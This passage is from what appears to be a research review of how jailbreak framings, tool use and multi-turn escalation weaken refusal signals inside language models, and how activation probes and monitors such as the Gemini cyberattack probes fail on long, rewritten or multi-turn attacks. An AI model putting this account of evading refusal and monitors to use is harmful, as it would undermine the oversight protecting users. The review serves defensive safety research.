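The raised threshold and the change of components are separate findings, because either could happen without the other. The results suggest that the change of components does not explain the drop in refusals. Gemma-4-12B's harmfulness directions in chat and with tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.25, yet its refusal rate fell the least, by 15.5 points. Qwen3-32B's directions were more alike, at 0.61, but its refusal rate fell by 67.3 points. The threshold tracks the drop in refusals more closely, but this is partly because the researchers calculated it from refusal rates.

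Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether restoring a model's refusal signal prevents unsafe tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts as matched triples: a plain chat request, the same request with tools, and a more pressing version with tools. Activation along the refusal direction was lower with tools in four of five models, and lower activation predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. They then reset each tool prompt's activation along that direction to its value on the matching chat prompt. If the weaker signal were the whole cause, this should have restored safe behaviour. In four models it reversed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls, mostly by leading the model to make no call at all. In Gemma-3-27B it reversed 90%, but that model had made few unsafe calls before the reset.

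This fits a refusal threshold that rises when the model has tools, since a signal as strong as the one in chat would then be too weak to trigger a refusal. But the result is not decisive. In Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, ablating the direction made the models refuse more often in chat, so it was probably not a good refusal direction for them. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts with tools were worded differently from the chat prompts.

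### Building matched prompts

As with any context shift, a useful set of prompts changes one thing at a time.

| Compare | To isolate the effect of |
|---|---|
| A harmful request and a minimally rewritten harmless version | Harmfulness, apart from topic and task |
| The standard template, a different template, and the standard one with single tokens removed | The template as a whole and its individual tokens |
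| Plain chat and chat padded to the length of the tool prompt | Length |
| Plain chat and an agent prompt without tools | The description of the model's role |
| An agent prompt with and without tools, both asking for prose | The availability of tools |
| Tools with a request for prose and tools with an instruction to act | The instruction to act |
| Tool descriptions in JSON and in plain text | Format |
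| The same prompt with reasoning on and off | The chain of thought |

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses both template comparisons to check whether a loss of safety in distilled models depends on the template. Safety fell in every format tested, but by different amounts.

Each condition needs several wordings and several sampled replies. Gupta and colleagues took only the requests that a model had refused in chat, then measured how many led to unsafe calls when the model had tools. This stops a low refusal rate in chat from distorting the comparison, but a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. Running the chat condition twice shows how many refusals would have disappeared anyway. All conditions should also be scored the same way. When a model has tools but must answer in prose, this means checking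 for both harmful function calls and harmful help in the text.

For activations, the experimenter can either keep the chat direction in each condition, which tests whether a monitor built on chat still works, or estimate a new one, which tests whether the information is still there in some form. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.740 with the chat direction and 0.834 with a direction estimated from the tool prompts. For a reasoning model, the experimenter should take these measurements at the last prompt token, at several points in the chain of thought and at the template tokens that close it.

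## Jailbreak framings and conversations of several turns

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Usually the request stays much the same and the text around it changes. The user may give the model a character to play, set the request inside a story or professional scenario, reword it until it sounds innocent, present it as a programming task, or work up to it over several turns.

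Developers add tools or a reasoning mode because a product needs them, and any effect on refusal is a side effect. People keep a jailbreak, however, because it stops the model from refusing, so the behaviour has changed by definition. Researchers still need to find out where the process from reading the request to refusing it broke down.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token after it. They sorted plain instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. This gave four groups, because models sometimes accept harmful instructions and refuse harmless ones.

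At the last instruction token, activations for harmful requests that the model had answered lay closer to those for harmful requests it had refused, and activations for wrongly refused harmless requests lay closer to those for other harmless ones. At the last template token, activations grouped by the model's response, so answered harmful requests lay with answered harmless ones. The two positions therefore give separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied between risk categories, while refusal directions were more uniform.

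Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so this test can't tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues instead followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't alter the model's judgement of harm.

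That conclusion goes a little too far, because "No" is a word of refusal. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" on harmful requests, where the right answer is "Certainly". If the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, it would hide any change in the model's underlying judgement. Zhao and colleagues accepted part of this point when a reader raised it, and described the direction as mostly eliciting words that express refusal. The experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects.

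The refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. In those cases the model represents the prompt as harmful but complies anyway. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for the guardrail Llama Guard 3.

Other jailbreaks do weaken the harmfulness signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that this signal was significantly weaker at the end of the instruction for successful jailbreaks in most of the models it tested. The reduction was large in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. *JailbreakLens* (2024) describes a nested-fiction prompt whose activations resembled those of a safe prompt.

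The token at which a direction is measured can also distort the reading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token in 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the readings depended largely on which token ended the instruction. If harmful examples tend to end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, a direction estimated from them may partly detect punctuation. Jailbreak framings often change how a request ends, so a low reading on a jailbreak prompt needs a control for the final token.

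### Persona, rewriting and code

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals on three kinds of successful jailbreak. It also estimated a second pair of directions from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The reply harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and the reply refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies. The table shows the pattern in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

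| Prompt | Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the template tokens | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Both high |
| Persona framing | High | Low | Both high |
| Rewritten request | Lower than for harmless prompts | High | Both high |
| Code framing | About the same as for harmless prompts | About the same as for harmless prompts | Harmfulness moderate, refusal weak |

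Persona framing fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the model detects harm but still complies. In the other two cases, the model seems not to detect the harm when it processes the prompt. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests register as less harmful than harmless ones because the new wording resembles educational or safety-minded text.

The rewritten requests are an exception because they activated the refusal direction and the model still answered them. High activation at the template tokens is therefore not enough to produce a refusal. This result does not fit well with the paper's broader statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply begins.

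The signals returned during the reply. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to change its reply. They did not test this timing by intervening, and they measured the signal for each kind of prompt at the reply token where it peaked, which biases the measurements upward. The earlier finding that models often refuse to continue when researchers insert the assistant header into a harmful reply suggests that a late signal can still have an effect, given the right cue.

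The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. Persona framing and rewriting left moderate to high readings on both directions, and only code framing clearly looked harmless. Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in the replies of three other model families, but how far the directions separated in the prompt varied by family.

### Training the two signals to rise together

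If a jailbreak works by lowering one signal, it might fail when both signals rise together. Chua and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models with an extra penalty on harmful requests:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine similarity between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction, and the margin m is 0.5. If a request has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises only p_ref. On harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive similarity. A matching penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, and two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its behaviour on harmless ones close to the original.

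A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for compliance, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.47 is therefore an average level of compliance, not a 47% success rate. The last column gives the share of harmless requests in one benchmark that the model refused.

| Model | Rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
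| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 0.109 |
| The same after training | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.417 | 0.091 |
| The same after training | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.026 |

General ability barely changed. Without the two coupling penalties, the same training lowered Llama's average score on rewriting, persuasion and code from 0.492 to 0.233, while the full method lowered it to 0.120. Ordinary refusal training with a constraint on harmless behaviour therefore produced about 70% of the improvement in Llama, and about half in Qwen. On Llama, coupling at the prompt alone or in the reply alone did about as well as coupling at both, and the main advantage of using both was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

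Resistance to code framing hardly improved. Chua and colleagues argue that the penalty gives almost no gradient when an activation lies at right angles to both directions. This seems wrong for a cosine penalty, whose gradient is largest at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training data probably included few or no requests framed as code, so the model never learned to produce either signal for them. Code framing also remained the most effective of the four framings in the larger models they tested, at 0.242 in Llama-3.1-70B and 0.438 in Qwen2.5-72B.

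Chua and colleagues did not include persona framing in their behavioural tests, although it gives the clearest example of a lowered refusal signal. They also did not test attacks designed with the coupling in mind, and they found that further fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes the coupling.

### Taking role-play apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied role-play in more detail, using four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario around the request, and a suffix with the task and output instructions. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Across models and benchmarks, average refusal rates fell from 41–99% on plain requests to 0–10% with the full role-play. For three of the models, the plain prompts also had a default system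 message that the role-play prompts lacked, which may account for some of the fall.

They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of it remained in role-play. They calculated this share, called retention, with the formula that Oppong and colleagues used for the share of the English signal retained in other languages. In late layers, for requests that the model refused when asked plainly but not in role-play, retention was 0.75 to 0.80 across the tokens of the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the reply. For requests that the model still refused in role-play, retention at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30, so the model can evidently still refuse after losing about 70% of this signal.

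This matches the persona row in the table above, and averaging over all the tokens of the request makes the result less sensitive to how the request ends. But two features of the design could exaggerate the gap. The suffix comes after the request, so it cannot affect the first measurement, and the harmless partners were an imperfect baseline. In one Llama experiment with a scenario and suffix, a judge model found harmful content in 31% of the replies to harmless requests, and rated 57% of the replies as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The difference at the start of the reply may shrink partly because the model is about to write similar text in both cases.

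The parts of the prompt had much larger effects together than alone. On average across three models, adding the scenario to a plain request raised harmful compliance by 5.4 percentage points, but adding it to a request that already had the suffix raised compliance by 39.4 points. Testing each part of a framing separately would therefore underestimate the parts' combined effect.

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited activations at the template tokens that open the reply, leaving the prompt unchanged. Adding back the lost difference restored refusal, in some settings for every request, but they tested the edit on the same requests they had used to estimate it. In a separate experiment with held-out requests, they shifted the activations towards their average without the scenario or without the suffix. This reduced harmful compliance in all four models when the prompt had no persona. With a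 persona, the effects were less consistent and almost absent in Qwen3-14B. Removing the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

In Llama-3.1-8B they traced the effects to particular components by replacing a component's output at the template tokens with its output on the same request without the scenario, or without the suffix. They also tried the reverse, inserting the output from the request with the scenario or suffix into the run without it.

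| Components replaced | Part of the prompt | Change in harmful compliance when its effect is removed | Change when its effect is inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (15,4), (15,5) and (15,7) | Scenario | −56.2 points | +20.5 points |
| MLP layer 10 | Suffix | −33.3 points | +10.9 points |
| Heads (12,4), (12,13) and (12,22) | Suffix | −29.5 points | +1.2 points |

Random groups of heads in the same layers did not reproduce the reductions, so the scenario and the suffix seem to act through different components, even within a single kind of jailbreak. Edits that remove an effect work much better than edits that insert one, so these components contribute to the failure but can't produce most of it alone.

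What the components compute remains unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads distinguish between acting out a scenario and analysing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of instruction changed compliance, but so did swapping them between two wordings of the analysis instruction. Most of the held-out requests had also appeared in earlier stages of the project, so this test of the components was closer to a repeat than an independent test.

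### A weaker signal or a different mechanism

When a framing defeats refusal, the refusal mechanism may still be intact but receive too little input. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested this on Qwen3.5-VL-27B with a milder change in framing. They wrote harmful messages in three matched forms: a statement, the same words as a question, and the question followed by an affirmation that restores the original meaning. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the reaffirmed questions.

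In 13 cases the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms, although its output for the reaffirmed question endorsed the original message every time. Xu and colleagues copied the activations from the last 21 positions of the statement's prompt, at one late layer, into the run on the reaffirmed question. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. They divided the difference between the two sets of activations into the part along the change from statement to question, and the rest. Adding back the first part restored refusal in 11 cases, but in only one after they removed the refusal direction from it. Adding the rest restored refusal in none.

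The threshold model used earlier for refusal across languages can explain this. Suppose the threshold is 4, and the statement gives a signal of 5, the question 1 and the reaffirmed question 3.5. Adding 1.5 to the signal raises the reaffirmed question to 5, which triggers a refusal, but raises the plain question only to 2.5. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the edit that restored refusal for reaffirmed questions restored none for plain questions until they also made up the remaining shortfall along the refusal direction. On another 105 sets of prompts, the affirmation recovered 63% of the signal lost by turning the statement into a question.

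This is good evidence that the last step is shared and receives a weaker signal, which is the third of the four outcomes of a context shift. With tools, the threshold seems to rise instead. The evidence is limited to 13 selected cases in one model, and copying activations at a late layer can't show whether the same components produced them.

### Conversations that escalate

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the harmful one, building on the model's replies. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five of these conversations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it trained with "circuit breakers", a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful content. In earlier work, this training had cut the success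 of single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%, but automated multi-turn attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original model.

The researchers kept the wording of the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it. They used a classifier to label each token of the reply as harmful or harmless from the model's activation at that token. The classifier had been trained on single-turn exchanges, which it could sort almost perfectly. It labelled fewer tokens as harmful as more turns were included, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. With the full conversation included, the reply's activations looked more like those of the harmless examples. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the harmful content, the classifier labelled many more tokens of the same reply as harmful.

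They also tried to find which part of the history was responsible. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the division into turns made little difference. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations and barely changed it in others, which suggests that the user's messages account for much of the effect.

The effect of the conversation therefore seems to come from its content, and the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism receives different input. The same reply about how people once made something looks more like a history lesson after several questions about history than after a blunt request. But the classifier was trained on single exchanges, and the model might represent harm in longer conversations along a direction that the classifier does not detect. In that case, part of the mechanism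 would have changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far the classifier captures harmfulness rather than some other difference between the two kinds of text.

Two further experiments could separate these explanations. The first would train a classifier on long conversations, some harmful and some not, and test whether it finds harm in the replies that the single-turn classifier missed. The second would use Xu and colleagues' method to copy activations from the direct request into the last few tokens of the conversation before the reply. If the model then refuses, the final step still works, and the conversation had kept a signal from reaching it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results show that a shift accompanies the jailbreak but not that it causes the model to comply.

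Their results also make Chua and colleagues' finding that harm signals return during the reply less reassuring. That finding held for single prompts with a persona or rewritten request. In an escalating conversation, the reply can look harmless to a classifier trained on single exchanges. The two studies used different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a monitor that reads only the reply should be tested on both single prompts and escalating conversations.

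### What a refusal check needs to cover

A refusal direction estimated from plain harmful requests describes the case in which the model recognises harm and that recognition reaches the start of the reply. Jailbreaks can interrupt this process at different points, and each kind of monitor misses some of them. In Chua and colleagues' Llama results, a monitor that reads harmfulness at the end of the instruction would catch persona framing but miss rewritten requests and code. A monitor that reads the refusal signal at the template tokens would miss persona framing but flag rewritten requests, even though the model then answers them.

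A check should therefore include several kinds of framing, and report each one separately, because an average would hide the framing for which a signal disappears. For each framing it needs:

- a harmless request in the same framing, with the same ending, since the framing alone changes the activations
- readings of both signals across the request, at the template tokens and in the first part of the reply
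- requests that the model still refuses in that framing, to show what separates failures from refusals
- an intervention that restores the missing signal, tested on the harmless requests as well

The last item matters because an edit can restore refusal by making the model refuse everything, as the 87-point rise in Gemma's refusals of harmless requests shows. For conversations, the check should keep the final reply fixed while adding earlier turns one at a time, then run the longest version again as a single message. If the readings change with the text but not with the division into turns, single-message tests can replace some multi-turn tests, provided they contain the whole history.

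## Deciding what can be claimed about deployment

A developer who has found a mechanism usually wants to rely on it in a deployed model, but the evidence comes from a limited set of test prompts. Getting from that evidence to a claim about the deployed model takes several steps.

### The inference, step by step

Call the mechanism M and the behaviour B. The argument goes like this:

1. In the tested contexts, M produces B.
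2. The contexts in use differ from the tested ones only in ways that someone has listed, such as language or length.
3. Those differences leave M's components and signals as they were.
4. Those differences leave M strong enough to produce B.
5. Any tool that relies on M, such as a probe or an edit to the activations, works as well in those contexts as it did in the tests.
6. Therefore M will produce B in use, and the tool will work there.

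If each of the first five statements independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table shows which statement each kind of change can make false.

| Change | Example | Statement it makes false |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Head (9,9) in GPT-2 small receives different signals when the two names swap places | 3 |
| Language | Harmful requests in Yoruba barely register as harmful | 4 |
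| More items in a list | The signal for position blurs in the middle of a list of twenty | 4 |
| More text around a request | A guardrail misses a short unsafe passage in a long harmless text | 4 or 5 |
| Tools | Partly different neurons feed the harm signal, which must also be stronger to trigger a refusal | 3 and 4 |
| Persona framing | The model registers the harm, but little of the refusal signal reaches the start of the reply | 4 |
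| Earlier turns | A harmful reply looks harmless to a classifier trained on single exchanges | 5, and possibly 3 |
| A context nobody listed | – | 2 |

The first statement can be false even if the context stays the same, because the apparent mechanism may be an artefact of the discovery method. *Certified Circuits* offers a partial safeguard by guaranteeing that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the discovery dataset. The guarantee covers changes to the sample of prompts, so it wouldn't extend to a new language.

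When one of these statements is false, the conclusion may still be true. A model that uses different neurons when it has tools could refuse just as often. But the developer no longer has a reason to expect that it will, and has to test whether it does.

### Stating the range of a claim

Philosophers of science have long dealt with causal claims that hold only within limits. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold when certain other things change. The changes under which it would hold make up its domain of invariance. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) uses the example of Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The law fails if the spring stretches too far, but it is still a causal law within its range.

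Woodward distinguishes changes in background conditions, such as the colour of the spring, from interventions on the variables in the claim, such as the stretch. A claim can hold under background changes and still fail under interventions. Suppose all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes. That remains true wherever Mars is in its orbit, but putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. Likewise, a falling barometer goes with storms in many conditions, but fixing its needle in place doesn't change the weather.

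A claim about a mechanism therefore needs two ranges. The range of interventions covers which component or direction the experimenter changed, by how much, and what happened to the behaviour. This range is narrow for Pan and colleagues' edit for tool prompts, since doubling the edit's strength made most of the model's outputs unusable. The range of background conditions covers the languages, lengths, templates and framings in which the intervention had the same effect. Research papers often report the first range in detail and mention the second only in a sentence about limitations.

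The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes the scope of a generalisation, meaning how many systems it applies to, from its depth, meaning how much it reveals about what the outcome depends on. On Woodward's account, wider scope doesn't make an explanation better, but for deployment, scope matters most. A circuit that explains the indirect-object task in detail for one sentence template may be a deep explanation and still be of little use to a developer whose users write in their own words.

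### Monitoring, editing and predicting

How much of the argument a developer needs depends on what the mechanism is for.

The signal that a monitor uses to raise an alarm only has to correlate with the harm. It doesn't have to cause anything, and the model doesn't have to act on it. Under persona framing, a reading of harmfulness stays high while the model complies, which is when an alarm is most useful. However, the signal must look the same in the new context and stay on the same side of the alarm threshold.

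Editing a model is an intervention, so it requires a causal link between the mechanism and the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the effects of steering (adding a direction to the activations) depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model's architecture. Steering may also suppress a behaviour without changing the computation that produces it.

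Success at one use does not guarantee success at the other. Removing the English refusal direction changed the model's answers to Bashkir requests, although the unmodified model seldom refused them. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports the opposite case in a study of recall errors. The researchers gave models lists that paired things with actions, then asked for the action that went with one of the things. A probe could often read the right action from the activations when the model had answered wrongly. In a replication on eight models, the probe was right on 47% to 80% of the model's errors, compared with 25% for picking a listed action at random. The researchers then pushed the activations towards the probe's answer at a fixed place in the network. This repaired 25% to 59% of the errors in the four Pythia models but at most 19% in the other four. Pushing towards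 the correct answer itself repaired only 13% to 38% in those four, so the problem was where the researchers pushed rather than the probe.

Predicting failures is the most demanding use because the developer has to know when the mechanism will work and when it won't. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In the indirect-object task, the known mechanism computes whether the right name is the first or the second. For each new prompt, they copied the part of the residual stream that holds this position into runs on prompts the model was known to get right. If the answers switched to the name in the copied position, the model had probably computed the position correctly on the new prompt, and its answer there was probably right.

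When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last prompt token. Across ten such shifts in five tasks, the method did best on eight. It helped less where researchers know only part of the mechanism. On multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, before any shift, it did slightly worse than the model's confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The researchers also found that some early-layer representations control the answer strongly but predict errors poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its answer is right.

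These uses also differ in what must stay the same across contexts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists several senses in which two models can have the same circuit, including the same function, position in the network, relations between parts and geometry. These distinctions also apply to two contexts in one model. A prediction may need only the same function, but a monitor or an edit needs the same geometry at the same position, since both use a fixed direction at a fixed layer.

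### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of taking a probe from test prompts to a product. The Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Each probe uses activations from a middle layer, which the model computes anyway, so running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt.

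The training data included short attacks, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations and ordinary user traffic. The researchers kept long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by another model out of training. The long prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column shows the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

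| Test prompts | Kind used in training | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Missed attacks* | | | | | |
| Short | Yes | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Several turns | Yes | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long | No | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten by a model | No | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
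| *False alarms* | | | | | |
| Short ordinary traffic | Yes | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short security questions | Yes | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security talk, several turns | Yes | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Long ordinary traffic | No | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The two older designs did acceptably on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones because of how they combine token scores. The averaging probe takes the mean score over all tokens. The attention probe takes a weighted mean, with learned weights that favour suspicious tokens, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh them. Suppose that 100 attack tokens each have a weight of 148 and a score of 6, while every other token has a weight of 1 and a score of −1. Among 900 harmless tokens, the attack tokens carry 94% of the total weight, and the prompt scores 5.6. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, the same attack tokens carry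 1.6%, and the prompt scores −0.9.

The chosen probe averages scores only within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a window inside the attack scores 6 however long the prompt is. Kramár and colleagues trained it on short prompts alone, and it missed 3.0% of the long attacks. They did not compare the model's circuits on short and long prompts, but a change of mechanism is an unlikely explanation for the older probes' failure, because a signal learned on short prompts was still detectable at individual tokens in long ones. Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, since a longer prompt gives more chances for some harmless token to score high. One probe that used the highest-scoring token for each of its attention heads missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

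Including long prompts in training also cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%. But training cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also found versions that take a maximum.

The chosen probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, although it had been trained on similar conversations, and 42.5% of the attacks that a model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probe's overall test error was only 2.6%, because the formula weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting suits a product in which attacks are rare, but it means that a probe can have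 a low overall error and still miss many attacks of a particular kind.

The last part of the design uses two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt that scores below the lower one goes through, a prompt that scores above the upper one counts as an attack, and anything in between goes to Gemini, a language model, to classify. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt.

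This arrangement helps only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. In the worked example, the long attack scored −0.9. If the lower threshold were −0.5, the attention probe would classify the attack as harmless and Gemini would never receive it. So a developer who adds a second classifier still has to check how the probe scores in each context. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products.

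### When a finding might carry over anyway

One reply to this caution is that the list of components is the wrong thing to track. Smoking causes lung cancer through many carcinogens, and as the encyclopedia entry points out, doctors are still right to tell people to stop smoking. A coarser description of a model might likewise be stable while the components vary.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives evidence for this. Three tiny transformers that learned the same task from different random starts ended up with almost unrelated weights. In each one, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations was enough to do the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. These subspaces, which the paper calls cores, were nearly orthogonal to each other, but after a statistical alignment their contents had a correlation of about 0.99. In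 six language models, from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single axis controlled whether verbs agreed with a singular or a plural subject. Flipping it swapped singular and plural throughout longer stretches of generated text.

That is good evidence that separate models can share an algorithm. It is weaker evidence that one model uses the same algorithm in different contexts, since Schiffman mostly compared models on the same controlled prompts. The tiny transformers also show why a stable algorithm may not be enough for monitoring, because a probe reads fixed coordinates. If a context shift moved the core as far as a new random initialization does, every probe and edit built on the old coordinates would fail, even though the coarse description would remain true.

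A coarse description can also leave out the quantity that matters. "The model refuses when the harm signal passes a threshold" describes Rodríguez and colleagues' models fairly well both in chat and with tools, but it omits the level of the threshold, which was higher with tools.

Another reply is that some probes keep working when the inputs change. Ravulapalli and colleagues flagged likely errors by comparing a probe's answer with the model's. They froze the probe and tested it on new vocabulary, new filler text and a new amount of filler. Under each shift, it detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, by an average of 0.10 in AUC. With two shifts at once, it did better in five of the six. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports similar success with probes that detect whether an agent has read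 instructions that an attacker planted in its data. Probes trained only on English transferred well to Chinese, and vice versa.

These results are encouraging, but the probe could keep its advantage over the model's confidence while both predict less well. The recall task was artificial, with one-word answers, and the probe did little better than chance on bindings that a later instruction had overwritten, as when a user writes "actually, make that Tuesday." In the one model where the probe lost its advantage under combined shifts, that advantage had been only 0.018 in the original context. A small advantage there is a reason to expect little in other contexts.

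Frozen probes can also transfer poorly. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) took standard probes trained on one set of maths problems and tested them on another set in the same model, where their AUC averaged only 0.63. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised this to 0.753, but on average made no difference to probes for unsafe content. Frozen probes therefore transfer in some cases and not in others, and testing is the only way to find out which ones do.

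### Training and testing on the contexts that matter

If a probe fails on long prompts or in Hausa, the developer can train it on such inputs. The Gemini study shows that this can work, and Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured when it is necessary. Checkervarty tested probes for whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction, using four to six kinds of conversation for each.

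Any single kind of conversation was easy to learn. A probe typically made half its possible improvement with 7 to 11 examples of that kind. What differed was how far learning one kind helped with the others. A probe trained on one kind and tested on the rest had an average AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. Checkervarty turns this transfer score T into a rough estimate of how much more data a mixture of K kinds needs than a single kind:

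R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For high-stakes situations, which have four kinds, R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02, or about 1.1, so one kind nearly covers the others. For instruction following, which has six, R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3, but the measured value was about five. The estimate was within a factor of two on most test sets. A developer can calculate it from generated conversations before there is real traffic.

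But someone has to write the list of kinds that the formula starts from, so training on the contexts that matter still assumes that the developer has thought of them all.

Behavioural testing has the same problem, although for a claim that is only about behaviour, such as "the model refuses harmful requests in Portuguese", a direct test is simpler and more convincing than any circuit and needs no theory of how the model works. Huang and colleagues point out that such tests can rarely be comprehensive, because there are so many possible inputs. Four languages, four lengths, three tool settings, reasoning on or off and five framings already make 480 combinations, and role-play jailbreaks show that parts of a prompt can have much larger effects together than apart. Behavioural tests also can't flag a request as it arrives, which is a monitor's job.

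Some of the missing contexts are ones few people would think to list. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typos or grammatical errors. A typo sharply changes the activations at its own token, and the change fades over the next few tokens. A probe that reads only the typo's token can fail even when the model's reply stays fluent, but reading a few tokens later avoids the problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) looked at how the model is run, including the numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. Neither affected probes that read the prompt, but these settings can change the text the model generates, and therefore the result of a probe that reads the reply.

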